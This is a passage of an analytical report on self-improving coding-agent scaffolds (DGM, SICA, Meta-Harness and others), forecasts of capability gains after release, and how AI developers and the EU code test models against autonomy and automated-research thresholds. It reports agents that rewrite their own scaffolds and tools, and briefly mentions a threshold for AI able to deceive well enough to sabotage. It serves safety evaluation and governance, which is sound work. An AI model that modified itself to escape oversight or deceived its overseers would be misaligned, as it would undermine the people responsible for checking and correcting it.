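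SICA's final level is again about what people had achieved with the same model. Its success also raises doubts about the DGM's ablation. The version that always uses the best agent, which Zhang and colleagues designed to imitate SICA's method, reached only 39.7%. The starting agents and test tasks were different, so the archive may still help, but one run of each method isn't enough to determine how much.

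In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues had SICA improve itself on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, but it made little progress. The first version averaged 76%, while o3-mini alone, set to high reasoning effort, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of SICA's added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

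### Smaller gains from better starting points

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started with mini-SWE-agent instead of a deliberately weak agent and used no long search. They told the model that it could write its own tools, and prompted it after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. For one issue involving library records, the model wrote a script that converted the records from binary format into readable text. The agent discards its tools after each task.

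On the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark, this raised the scores of four models by 3.2 to 4.8 points over mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, from 70.6% to 75.4%, while its average cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Four gains in the same direction are more convincing than a single gain of this size, which could be due to chance. The improvement looked much larger in a test on just 50 tasks, where the same model went from 62% to 76%.

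A weak model can't use this freedom. GPT-5-Nano's score on those 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14% because the model didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent that writes the scaffold from the model that runs in it. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code reads the code, scores and full records of earlier scaffolds, then writes new ones. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. In a text classification test, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read the full records and 34.6% when it had only the code and scores.

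Meta-Harness started from two strong human-written scaffolds and raised Opus 4.6's score on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 74.7% to 76.4%, a gain of between one and two tasks. With the scaffold it produced, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best human-written scaffold on the leaderboard. Lee and colleagues used the same tasks to search for scaffolds and to report final scores, so the gains may be partly luck.

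*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a search that can change every part of a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the search raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

The table compares each method with human-written scaffolds around the same model. The first two rows compare the automated methods' scores on parts of SWE-bench Verified with the human-written scaffolds' scores on all of it.

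| Method and model | Benchmark | Start | Best | Human-written scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 49.0–62.2% |
| SICA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% | 49.0–62.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.6% | 75.4% | 70.6% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Meta-Harness, Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 58.0–81.8% |
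| Meta-Harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 33.7% | 37.6% | 13.9–35.5% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering, GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | – |

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% score from the published code. Even without it, scores for Opus 4.6 with human-written scaffolds range from 58.0% to 75.3%, so switching from a poor scaffold to a good one could raise a user's score far more than Meta-Harness did by improving a good one.

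An agent that starts with a high score can still make a sizable gain. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a rise from 68.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified for MemCoder, which builds a memory from a project's past code changes. That memory gives the model information about the project as well as a better way of working, and a user with a long-running project could supply a similar memory.

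### Where the gains level off

SICA has the most detailed public record of round-by-round progress. Its best SWE-bench score rose by 30 points in the first nine rounds and by only six points, or three tasks, in the next six rounds. The scores were erratic, falling to 27% in round 13 before reaching 53% in round 14, so it's hard to tell exactly when progress leveled off. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer DGM run would have kept improving.

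The similar scores from such different methods are more persuasive evidence that scaffold design has a practical limit. With the same model, two automated searches and several human teams all reached about 50% to 54%, and human-built systems reached about 60% by spending more on multiple attempts. Without a practical limit, one of the methods should have scored well above the others. But they may all have reached similar scores because they used the same ideas.

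Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether an optimised scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or just makes it more reliable on tasks it can already solve. They used Meta-Harness to improve scaffolds for small models, then ran each model many times on every task. On a test of predicting criminal charges, the new scaffold raised the single-attempt score by 25 points. With 64 attempts per task, the gain was only 3 points, as the model solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once with the old scaffold and 56 with the new one. About five sixths of the single-attempt gain came from tasks the model had already solved at least once with the old scaffold.

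The result was different when a better scaffold gave the model access to new information. When asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, the model with the old scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 runs. With the new scaffold, it searched for a name it had just found and answered correctly in 122 runs. Extra attempts with the old scaffold, however many, would probably not have found the article.

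On the hardest questions of this type, however, none of the 40 scaffolds from one search let an 8-billion-parameter model match a 32-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold. Kim and colleagues did not test software engineering, and larger models may behave differently. Their results still fit the pattern on SWE-bench, where scaffolds removed obstacles but a new generation of models raised scores more.

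Better reliability can matter a great deal even if the model solves no new kind of problem. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 35%. A scaffold could therefore make long projects practical by making the model more reliable at what it can already do, so a limit that holds on short tasks may not apply to long projects.

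### Whether this counts as self-improvement

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* argues that a higher coding score means the DGM has also become better at improving itself, because changing its own scaffold is a coding task. The loop has the structure of self-improvement, since each agent writes its successor and can pass on better tools. The ablation in which the first agent makes all the changes gives the claim some support.

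But improving an agent takes more than skill at fixing GitHub issues. The DGM relied on o1 to decide what to change, and on human-written software to choose the parents and run the tests. Some other systems are less restricted. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that safety rules shouldn't treat frozen weights as proof that a system has stopped improving. An agent that revises its work within a fixed set-up soon gets diminishing returns. If it can also write new tools and tests, it can make changes that were previously out of reach. Fixed weights would still impose a ceiling, but the system could change considerably before reaching it. The paper therefore recommends that auditors track changes to the scaffold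 as well as to the model. This is a reasonable precaution, but the argument is untested because the paper only proposes an experiment and doesn't run it.

Safety policies are mostly concerned with AI that speeds up AI research as a whole, including the training of better models, and none of the experiments here shows that. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code, but leave building them to future work because of the cost and complexity. The clearest sign of a self-reinforcing process would be larger gains in later rounds, but SICA's later rounds brought smaller gains than its earlier ones. Scaffold rewriting is an early form of self-improvement in its design, but its results so far look more like automated elicitation.

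That still matters for a released model, because automation makes elicitation faster and less dependent on skilled programmers. The agent writing the scaffold can also be much newer than the model that uses it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scaffolds for Haiku 4.5, and Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. A developer testing a model today therefore has to consider scaffolds that later models could write, even if the tested model could not.

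## Estimates and forecasts of gains after release

A developer who wants to allow for later scaffolds needs to estimate how much they could improve a model's performance. Percentage points are a poor unit for this because five points on one benchmark may take far more skill than five points on another. Researchers have therefore tried to express the gains as extra training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or as months of progress by newer models. These units are easier to interpret, but the estimates vary widely, and a detailed 2025 forecast greatly overstated how much a good scaffold would add a year later.

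### Gains measured in training compute

Models trained with more compute usually score higher, so compute can serve as a common currency for other improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
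2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that an enhancement improves performance as much as using five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to scaffolds, prompts, tools, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so only some of their estimates concern an unchanged model.

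The estimates draw on published results rather than new experiments, and these results often allow only a lower limit. For example, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS, which searches through a tree of possible actions, scored higher than GPT-4 given a simple prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to answer each problem.

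When a paper reports scores for models of two sizes, a more exact conversion is possible. One case involves a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems so that the best one can go forward. Training the verifier on human judgements of each step, instead of on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model pre-trained with roughly 200 times the compute scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller model. So 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. If equal multiples of compute always add equal numbers of points, 8 points correspond to

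200^(8/20) ≈ 8

and the compute-equivalent gain is about 8.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning a model for these enhancements typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. The increase in the cost of running the model ranged from none to more than a hundredfold.

### Why the factor depends on the task

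The same enhancement can produce very different gains on different tasks. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. It had no gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

For LATS, the estimate is more than 10 on HumanEval and about 400 on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles. The higher figure is much less reliable. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on HotpotQA, and LATS beat an earlier scaffold by 39 points, so Davidson and colleagues calculated 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. This assumes that each further tenfold increase in compute would have added another 15 points, based on data from only two models.

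A huge gain may also mean that extra training compute does little for the task. If a much larger model scores barely higher, even a modest improvement from a scaffold is equivalent to an enormous increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues used the same kind of formula and got a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting on a mathematics benchmark. They acknowledge that some of their figures look implausibly high.

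Gains from agent scaffolds are especially hard to convert into equivalent increases in training compute. A model without a scaffold can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent on a task that requires either. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent scaffolds instead. The SWE-bench data would suit this approach well, but most leading developers no longer disclose how much compute they use.

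In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to derive a trend from the individual factors, to estimate what a model could do with enhancements developed in the years after its release. This matters most when the model's weights are public or stolen. They adjusted each gain to a hypothetical average task and guessed how well it would combine with earlier enhancements. Their running total for scaffolds grew from 2 in July 2022 to 44 in October 2023, mostly because of LATS. Across all types of enhancement, the best-fitting line rose about tenfold a year.

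This rate would be remarkable, but it depends heavily on the guesses. Lifland and colleagues combine the five types by counting the largest gain in full, raising the next to the power of 0.6, the next to 0.36, and so on, then multiplying the results. Their latest totals for the five types (169, 161, 45, 44 and 16) give a combined gain of about 45,000. Multiplying the totals without these adjustments would give more than 800 million. The trend also includes fine-tuning, so it would be slower for an unchanged model. Lifland and colleagues published the work unfinished to get feedback, and they mainly conclude that forecasting these gains requires experiments.

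### METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured such gains directly. It used 195 fairly easy tasks from twelve families, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a simple web service and answering questions that require research. METR had not used any of them to develop its own scaffolds. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point the scores had levelled off.

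METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold. The raw pre-trained model, with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30%. This gain came from new weights and was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

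METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model picked one. The second model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%.

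The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to about 16 points. METR's four scaffolds roughly followed its progress over the previous year, so the gain can be crudely compared with the tenfold trend. If the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 took ten times the compute and added about 26 points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. This conversion is very uncertain, but it suggests that a year of scaffold work by one capable team added much less than tenfold compute would have.

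METR explains why its results could be off in either direction. It chose some task families because a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on the raw model's prompt, which may make OpenAI's training look more valuable than it was. On the other hand, METR had no direct access to the weights and left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so an outside scaffold can easily make a model less capable.

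METR's example testing protocol recommends a safety margin between the measured ability and the threshold, to cover later improvements by the developer or by outsiders. METR meant the experiment to inform the size of that margin but did not derive a number from it. It more firmly advises fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it, because a test of the raw GPT-4 would have missed most of its ability. For a model that has already had this training, METR tentatively concluded that a dramatic further gain is hard to achieve. It still expected substantial room for improvement, so a developer shouldn't treat 8 points as a safe upper limit.

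### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores that future models would reach with simple scaffolds and with highly tuned ones. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. On six older benchmarks, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, although some of these forecasts were for only two months ahead.

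Pimpale and colleagues made a low and a high forecast of scores on SWE-bench Verified. The low forecast used results from 17 models that they ran in a scaffold with a Bash shell, a Python shell and an editing tool. The high forecast added the best public leaderboard results, many of which came from scaffolds with special prompts or repeated attempts. They expected that by January 2026 the leading models would score 54% in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best one, a difference of 33 points.

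Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provides a good check. Guo and colleagues list its scores with mini-SWE-agent and with Anthropic's own scaffold.

| | Forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% |
| Difference | 33 points | 4.1 points |

The two scores fall on either side of the forecast date. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, dates Anthropic's 80.9% to 24 November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison and gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) report the 76.8% from a leaderboard update that was public by 19 February 2026. The day of that run is unclear, but the model had been available since November.

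The low forecast was about 23 points too low, and the high one was about 6 points too high. The best scores reached the high forecast within months. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Claude Mythos may have reached that level earlier, since Steel.dev's leaderboard lists an undated score of 93.9% for it.

Scores with simple scaffolds rose far faster than Pimpale and colleagues expected. Their low forecast was 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028. The SWE-bench team reached 65% with the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent in July 2025, and by 1 September 2026 Vals AI listed three models above 96% with the same scaffold.

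Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench was also too low. They expected an average score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, which they treated as the expert baseline, around December. Google DeepMind reported 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, released in 2025. The forecast had no separate high estimate for RE-Bench, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that METR's early results involved little tuning.

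### Why the forecast gap was far too wide

The low forecast started from scores that a better simple scaffold could have beaten. In Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33%, while the best public result with a model of that name was CodeStory's 62.2%. But Anthropic's two-tool scaffold, which was about as simple as Pimpale and colleagues', had already reached 49.0% with the October version. More than half of the 29-point gap therefore came from differences between two simple scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues' limit of 50 messages per run may have lowered their score, but they did not test a higher limit.

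Chatbot Arena ratings also predicted agent performance poorly. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was rated 1285 and the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1284, but in the same simple scaffold GPT-4o scored 20.6% and Claude 33.1%. People voting on chat answers evidently saw little of Claude's advantage in repairing software. As developers trained their models more for agent work, scores in a simple scaffold could rise much faster than the ratings. Models trained to reason at length probably added to the error. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for such models and might be too conservative.

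The two separate curves projected the old gap forward, as if new models would need as much help from their scaffolds as old ones did. But training gave the models many of the skills that scaffolds had supplied. The largest possible gap also shrank as benchmark scores rose. Opus 4.5 reached 76.8% in a minimal scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added at most 23.2 points.

The measured gap of 4.1 points is imperfect evidence because the two scores may involve different reasoning settings. The high forecast also drew on systems that made many attempts, and such a system might have raised Opus 4.5's score above 80.9%. But the gap was similar for Opus 4.7, which scored 82.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 87.6% in Anthropic's tests, and both gaps are far below 33 points.

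A developer who relied on this forecast in 2025 would have expected roughly the right best score but attributed far too much of it to scaffolds. That error matters when estimating how much a model might improve after release. Adding 33 points to every score from a simple scaffold would have been a very cautious margin for a model like Opus 4.5, and few strong models could have met it.

### Converting a scaffold gain into months

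A scaffold's benefit can also be measured by how long a user would have had to wait for a new model that did equally well without it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 66.4% in OpenHands, while Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. Using OpenHands instead of mini-SWE-agent therefore made up for the roughly three months between the two releases.

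But Wang's score of 66.4% is for five attempts. With one attempt, OpenHands scored 4.3 points below the newer model. Its gain over mini-SWE-agent was 7.8 points with one attempt and 13.6 with five, so the two gains need separate conversions.

The answer also depends on the assumed rate of model improvement. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, which took three months, added 12.1 points in mini-SWE-agent and 9.2 points in Anthropic's tools. Over the nine months to Claude Opus 4.5, scores in mini-SWE-agent rose by 24 points, though Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models. Dividing the OpenHands gains by each of these rates gives the following results.

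| Rate of model progress | Points a month | OpenHands, one attempt | OpenHands, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent | 4.0 | 1.9 months | 3.4 months |
| Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, Anthropic's tools | 3.1 | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent | 2.7 | 2.9 months | 5.1 months |

A reasonable estimate of the waiting time is thus two to three months for the scaffold with one attempt, and three to five months with five attempts. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much longer wait of 22 months, with the best scaffolds reaching 90% around March 2026 and simple ones in January 2028.

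The conversion assumes that progress between releases is steady, although a company's release dates depend partly on its business plans. It also assumes that every point is equally hard to gain, that one company's models represent the whole field, and that the two scaffolds ran with the same settings, though their temperatures probably differed. The 1.5-point lead over Sonnet 4 is only about seven tasks, so the two scores are best treated as equal, and chance alone could move the estimate by several weeks.

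The figure also measures how much better the scaffold was, not how quickly it appeared. OpenHands published the five-attempt score in April 2025, about a month before Sonnet 4 came out. Users of the older model could already have had roughly Sonnet 4's score then, if they paid for five runs and had a good critic.

### Why the months may differ for 2026 models

The gain from scaffolds appears to have changed less when measured in months of model progress than when measured in points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in Anthropic's scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 78.2%, and Opus 4.7, released in April, scored 82.0%. By that measure, Anthropic's scaffold was worth about four months of model progress, even though it added only 4.1 points, because scores were rising more slowly near the top of the benchmark.

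However, that figure relies on a developer's own score. OpenHands raised Opus 4.5's score to only 77.6%, four tasks more than mini-SWE-agent, which is too small a difference to convert into months of progress. Claude Opus 5.5 had even less room to improve. It passed at least 93% of Liu and Han's larger set in every scaffold, and with so few tasks left, a month of progress means very little.

Results on harder tasks show no sign of a large hidden gain from a fuller scaffold. Dan and colleagues classify 51 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 as hard. Kimi K3 solved 45 of them with both mini-SWE-agent and the fuller OpenCode. GLM-5.3 solved 43 with mini-SWE-agent and 44 with OpenCode, and Inkling, a weaker model, solved 29 and 32. If a fuller scaffold produces no measurable gain, the time it saves is also close to zero.

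*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) extends the comparison to longer work, a chain of coding requests that each build on the code left by the previous ones. Four models ran the chains in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller scaffolds. No model completed more chains in a fuller scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent. Across the twelve pairings of a model with a fuller scaffold, the differences ranged from zero to a loss of 29 points, and five of the losses were statistically significant. GLM-5.3-Flash did worst, because the richer tools made it break working code more often. Converted into time, a loss like that would set the model back by months.

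These scaffolds were general products not tuned for the chains, and the runs did not include repeated attempts with a selector, a method that accounted for much of the OpenHands gain in 2025. In Hu and colleagues' tests, fuller scaffolds still helped strong models rebuild whole programs, so the time saved may be longer on that kind of work. The three-month figure describes only one pair of Claude models on one benchmark.

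## Developers' tests against autonomy and self-improvement thresholds

A few months' worth of extra ability matters for safety mainly if it takes a model past a capability threshold. Developers define these thresholds by how much AI research a model could do, or by how much it speeds up the company's own research, rather than by benchmark scores. Adding a scaffold's gain to a test score therefore doesn't show whether the model has crossed one.

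### How three companies define the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains two tests for automated AI research, and passing either one meets the threshold. The first is passed if Anthropic's models can do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is passed if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

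Anthropic clarified its acceleration test in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the first wording was unclear. The test requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

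Anthropic gives the example of a period in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the pace would fit two such periods into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is a different and possibly much smaller change, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

OpenAI set its thresholds in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if a model could act as a superhuman research agent, or if new generations of models arrived in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and that pace lasted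 several months. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It crosses the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

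Thresholds for autonomy outside research are less settled. OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as its own category in 2024, but its 2025 framework moved long-range autonomy to a list of areas for further study. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, have access to sensitive assets, and can act independently and deceive well enough to make serious sabotage plausible.

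Scaffolds can help a model meet any of these definitions, but the cost limits restrict how much repeated attempts can contribute. Anthropic's limit allows five attempts at a piece of research if each costs as much as a human researcher, and fifty if each costs a tenth as much. The tests based on the speed of progress have no cost limit, and they count gains from a model's scaffold the same way as gains from its weights.

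### Rules on elicitation, margins and retesting

In August 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as a key part of its testing for the Medium level of model autonomy. Because outsiders kept improving scaffolds, the company cited its framework, under which testing should happen "continually and as often as needed", including after training.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is more specific about elicitation, requiring testers to use the best scaffolds then available and the model's strongest settings. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, but it does not quantify this uncertainty, so there is no fixed safety margin. The listed triggers for a new assessment include major changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, but not a better scaffold written by an outsider. OpenAI does say it follows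 progress in elicitation when it designs later tests.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a new round of comprehensive testing once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, such as better scaffolds, had accumulated. The company counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect.

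Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead. Each report covers all the models the company has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before the report, so old models continue to be assessed while they remain available. But Anthropic may analyse similar models together, and the main text of the policy does not require it to rerun old models in new scaffolds. The main text also sets no standard for elicitation and no fixed margin.

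Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Both rules concern new models, so neither would clearly apply if outsiders doubled what a two-year-old Claude model could do.

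Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold, so that an alert comes before a model could reach the capability threshold between two rounds of testing. It also tries to test models with the scaffolding that people are likely to build around them. The approach is sensible, but the size of the gap between the thresholds depends on a forecast of how fast scaffolds and models will improve.

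The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed duties of this kind, which apply to models that could pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, match the skill of people who might realistically misuse the model, and give the model scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

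Signatories must also update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think the report's safety argument no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained access to new tools. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four areas as the code, including loss of control.

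The EU code comes closest to treating later scaffolds as a normal part of a model's risk, but it leaves the size of the margin to each company. Its exception for unchanged models could also excuse a company from retesting when only the outside scaffolds have improved.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the experimental scaffold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before rewriting its policy. At the time, the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic could no longer use most of its automated tests to rule out that ability, because the model had reached or passed the levels set for those tests.

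In one of these tests, described in the Opus 4.6 system card, the model had to make a GPU kernel run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert 40 hours. With an experimental scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, more than double its result in the standard set-up. The standard result was therefore below 214-fold, so the model passed the 40-hour mark only with the experimental scaffold. Anthropic saw this as a sign that its usual tools were limiting the model's performance.

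This is the clearest case of a scaffold changing the result of a developer's own threshold test. But as on RE-Bench, the agent can measure its own progress, so the gain may not carry over to research where it can't. The gain also looks larger as a ratio of speedups than it would on RE-Bench's logarithmic scale, where a 427-fold speedup scores only about 13% higher than a 214-fold one.

Because the automated tests were nearly saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of its staff. In the end, none of the 16 participants believed that better scaffolding and tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The question included some safety margin because it covered tools that did not yet exist. However, it looked only three months ahead, and customers might use the model for much longer.

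The unanimous result is less solid than it sounds. Five participants first gave answers suggesting that the model was already good enough or could become so. When Anthropic contacted them, all five either said they had had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The corrections may well have been right, but as the card describes it, only people who had given the worrying answer got a second chance. The sample is also small. Even if all 16 had said no from the start, up to about 17% of similar staff could disagree, because at that rate a sample of 16 would still be unanimous about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

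Surveys of people who use a model every day can reveal work that no benchmark covers. But Anthropic's employees, who answered the surveys, have a stake in releasing its models and can't know what outsiders will build.

Anthropic argued more broadly in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* later found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The finding is about the quality of the evidence and doesn't imply that METR thought the model had crossed a threshold.

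### From testing a model to measuring a company's pace

Once models pass nearly all the available tasks, those tasks can't show how close a model is to replacing researchers. Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached this point by August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blogger found it noticeably less confident. Anthropic's later judgments have relied more on how fast its models are improving.

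On this measure, Anthropic was already close to its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of an AI system, quotes the August report as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which was allowed to see the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's own example, that would mean a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

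In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

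Anthropic reached similar conclusions about individual models in its autumn system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and engineers and found that it sped up internal research in line with existing trends. METR's test findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Claude Opus 5.5 card, from later that month, gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times.

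METR then published a much deeper study on 5 November, based on internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR compared the growth of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmark scores before and after October 2025, and found that the growth rate had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

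| Estimate | Published | Pace compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, public version | August 2026 | Below 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| METR's calculation from the private Risk Report | November 2026 | 1.97 |
| METR's own study | November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

The confidence interval in METR's study extends well to both sides of 2, so reasonable people could disagree about the threshold. The table doesn't show a trend, because the estimates cover different periods and may use different baselines.

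Staff reports make the acceleration look far larger. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If this were accurate and all of the work mattered equally, one might expect progress to have more than doubled. Some of the gap may be a delay, because the internal models are new, but people are also poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. The figures illustrate why Anthropic separates productivity from progress.

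Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next models on 9 November. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, in documents for its stock market listing, the company said the model had met it. Zinner quotes both documents. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo's coverage, also describes the change in the filings.

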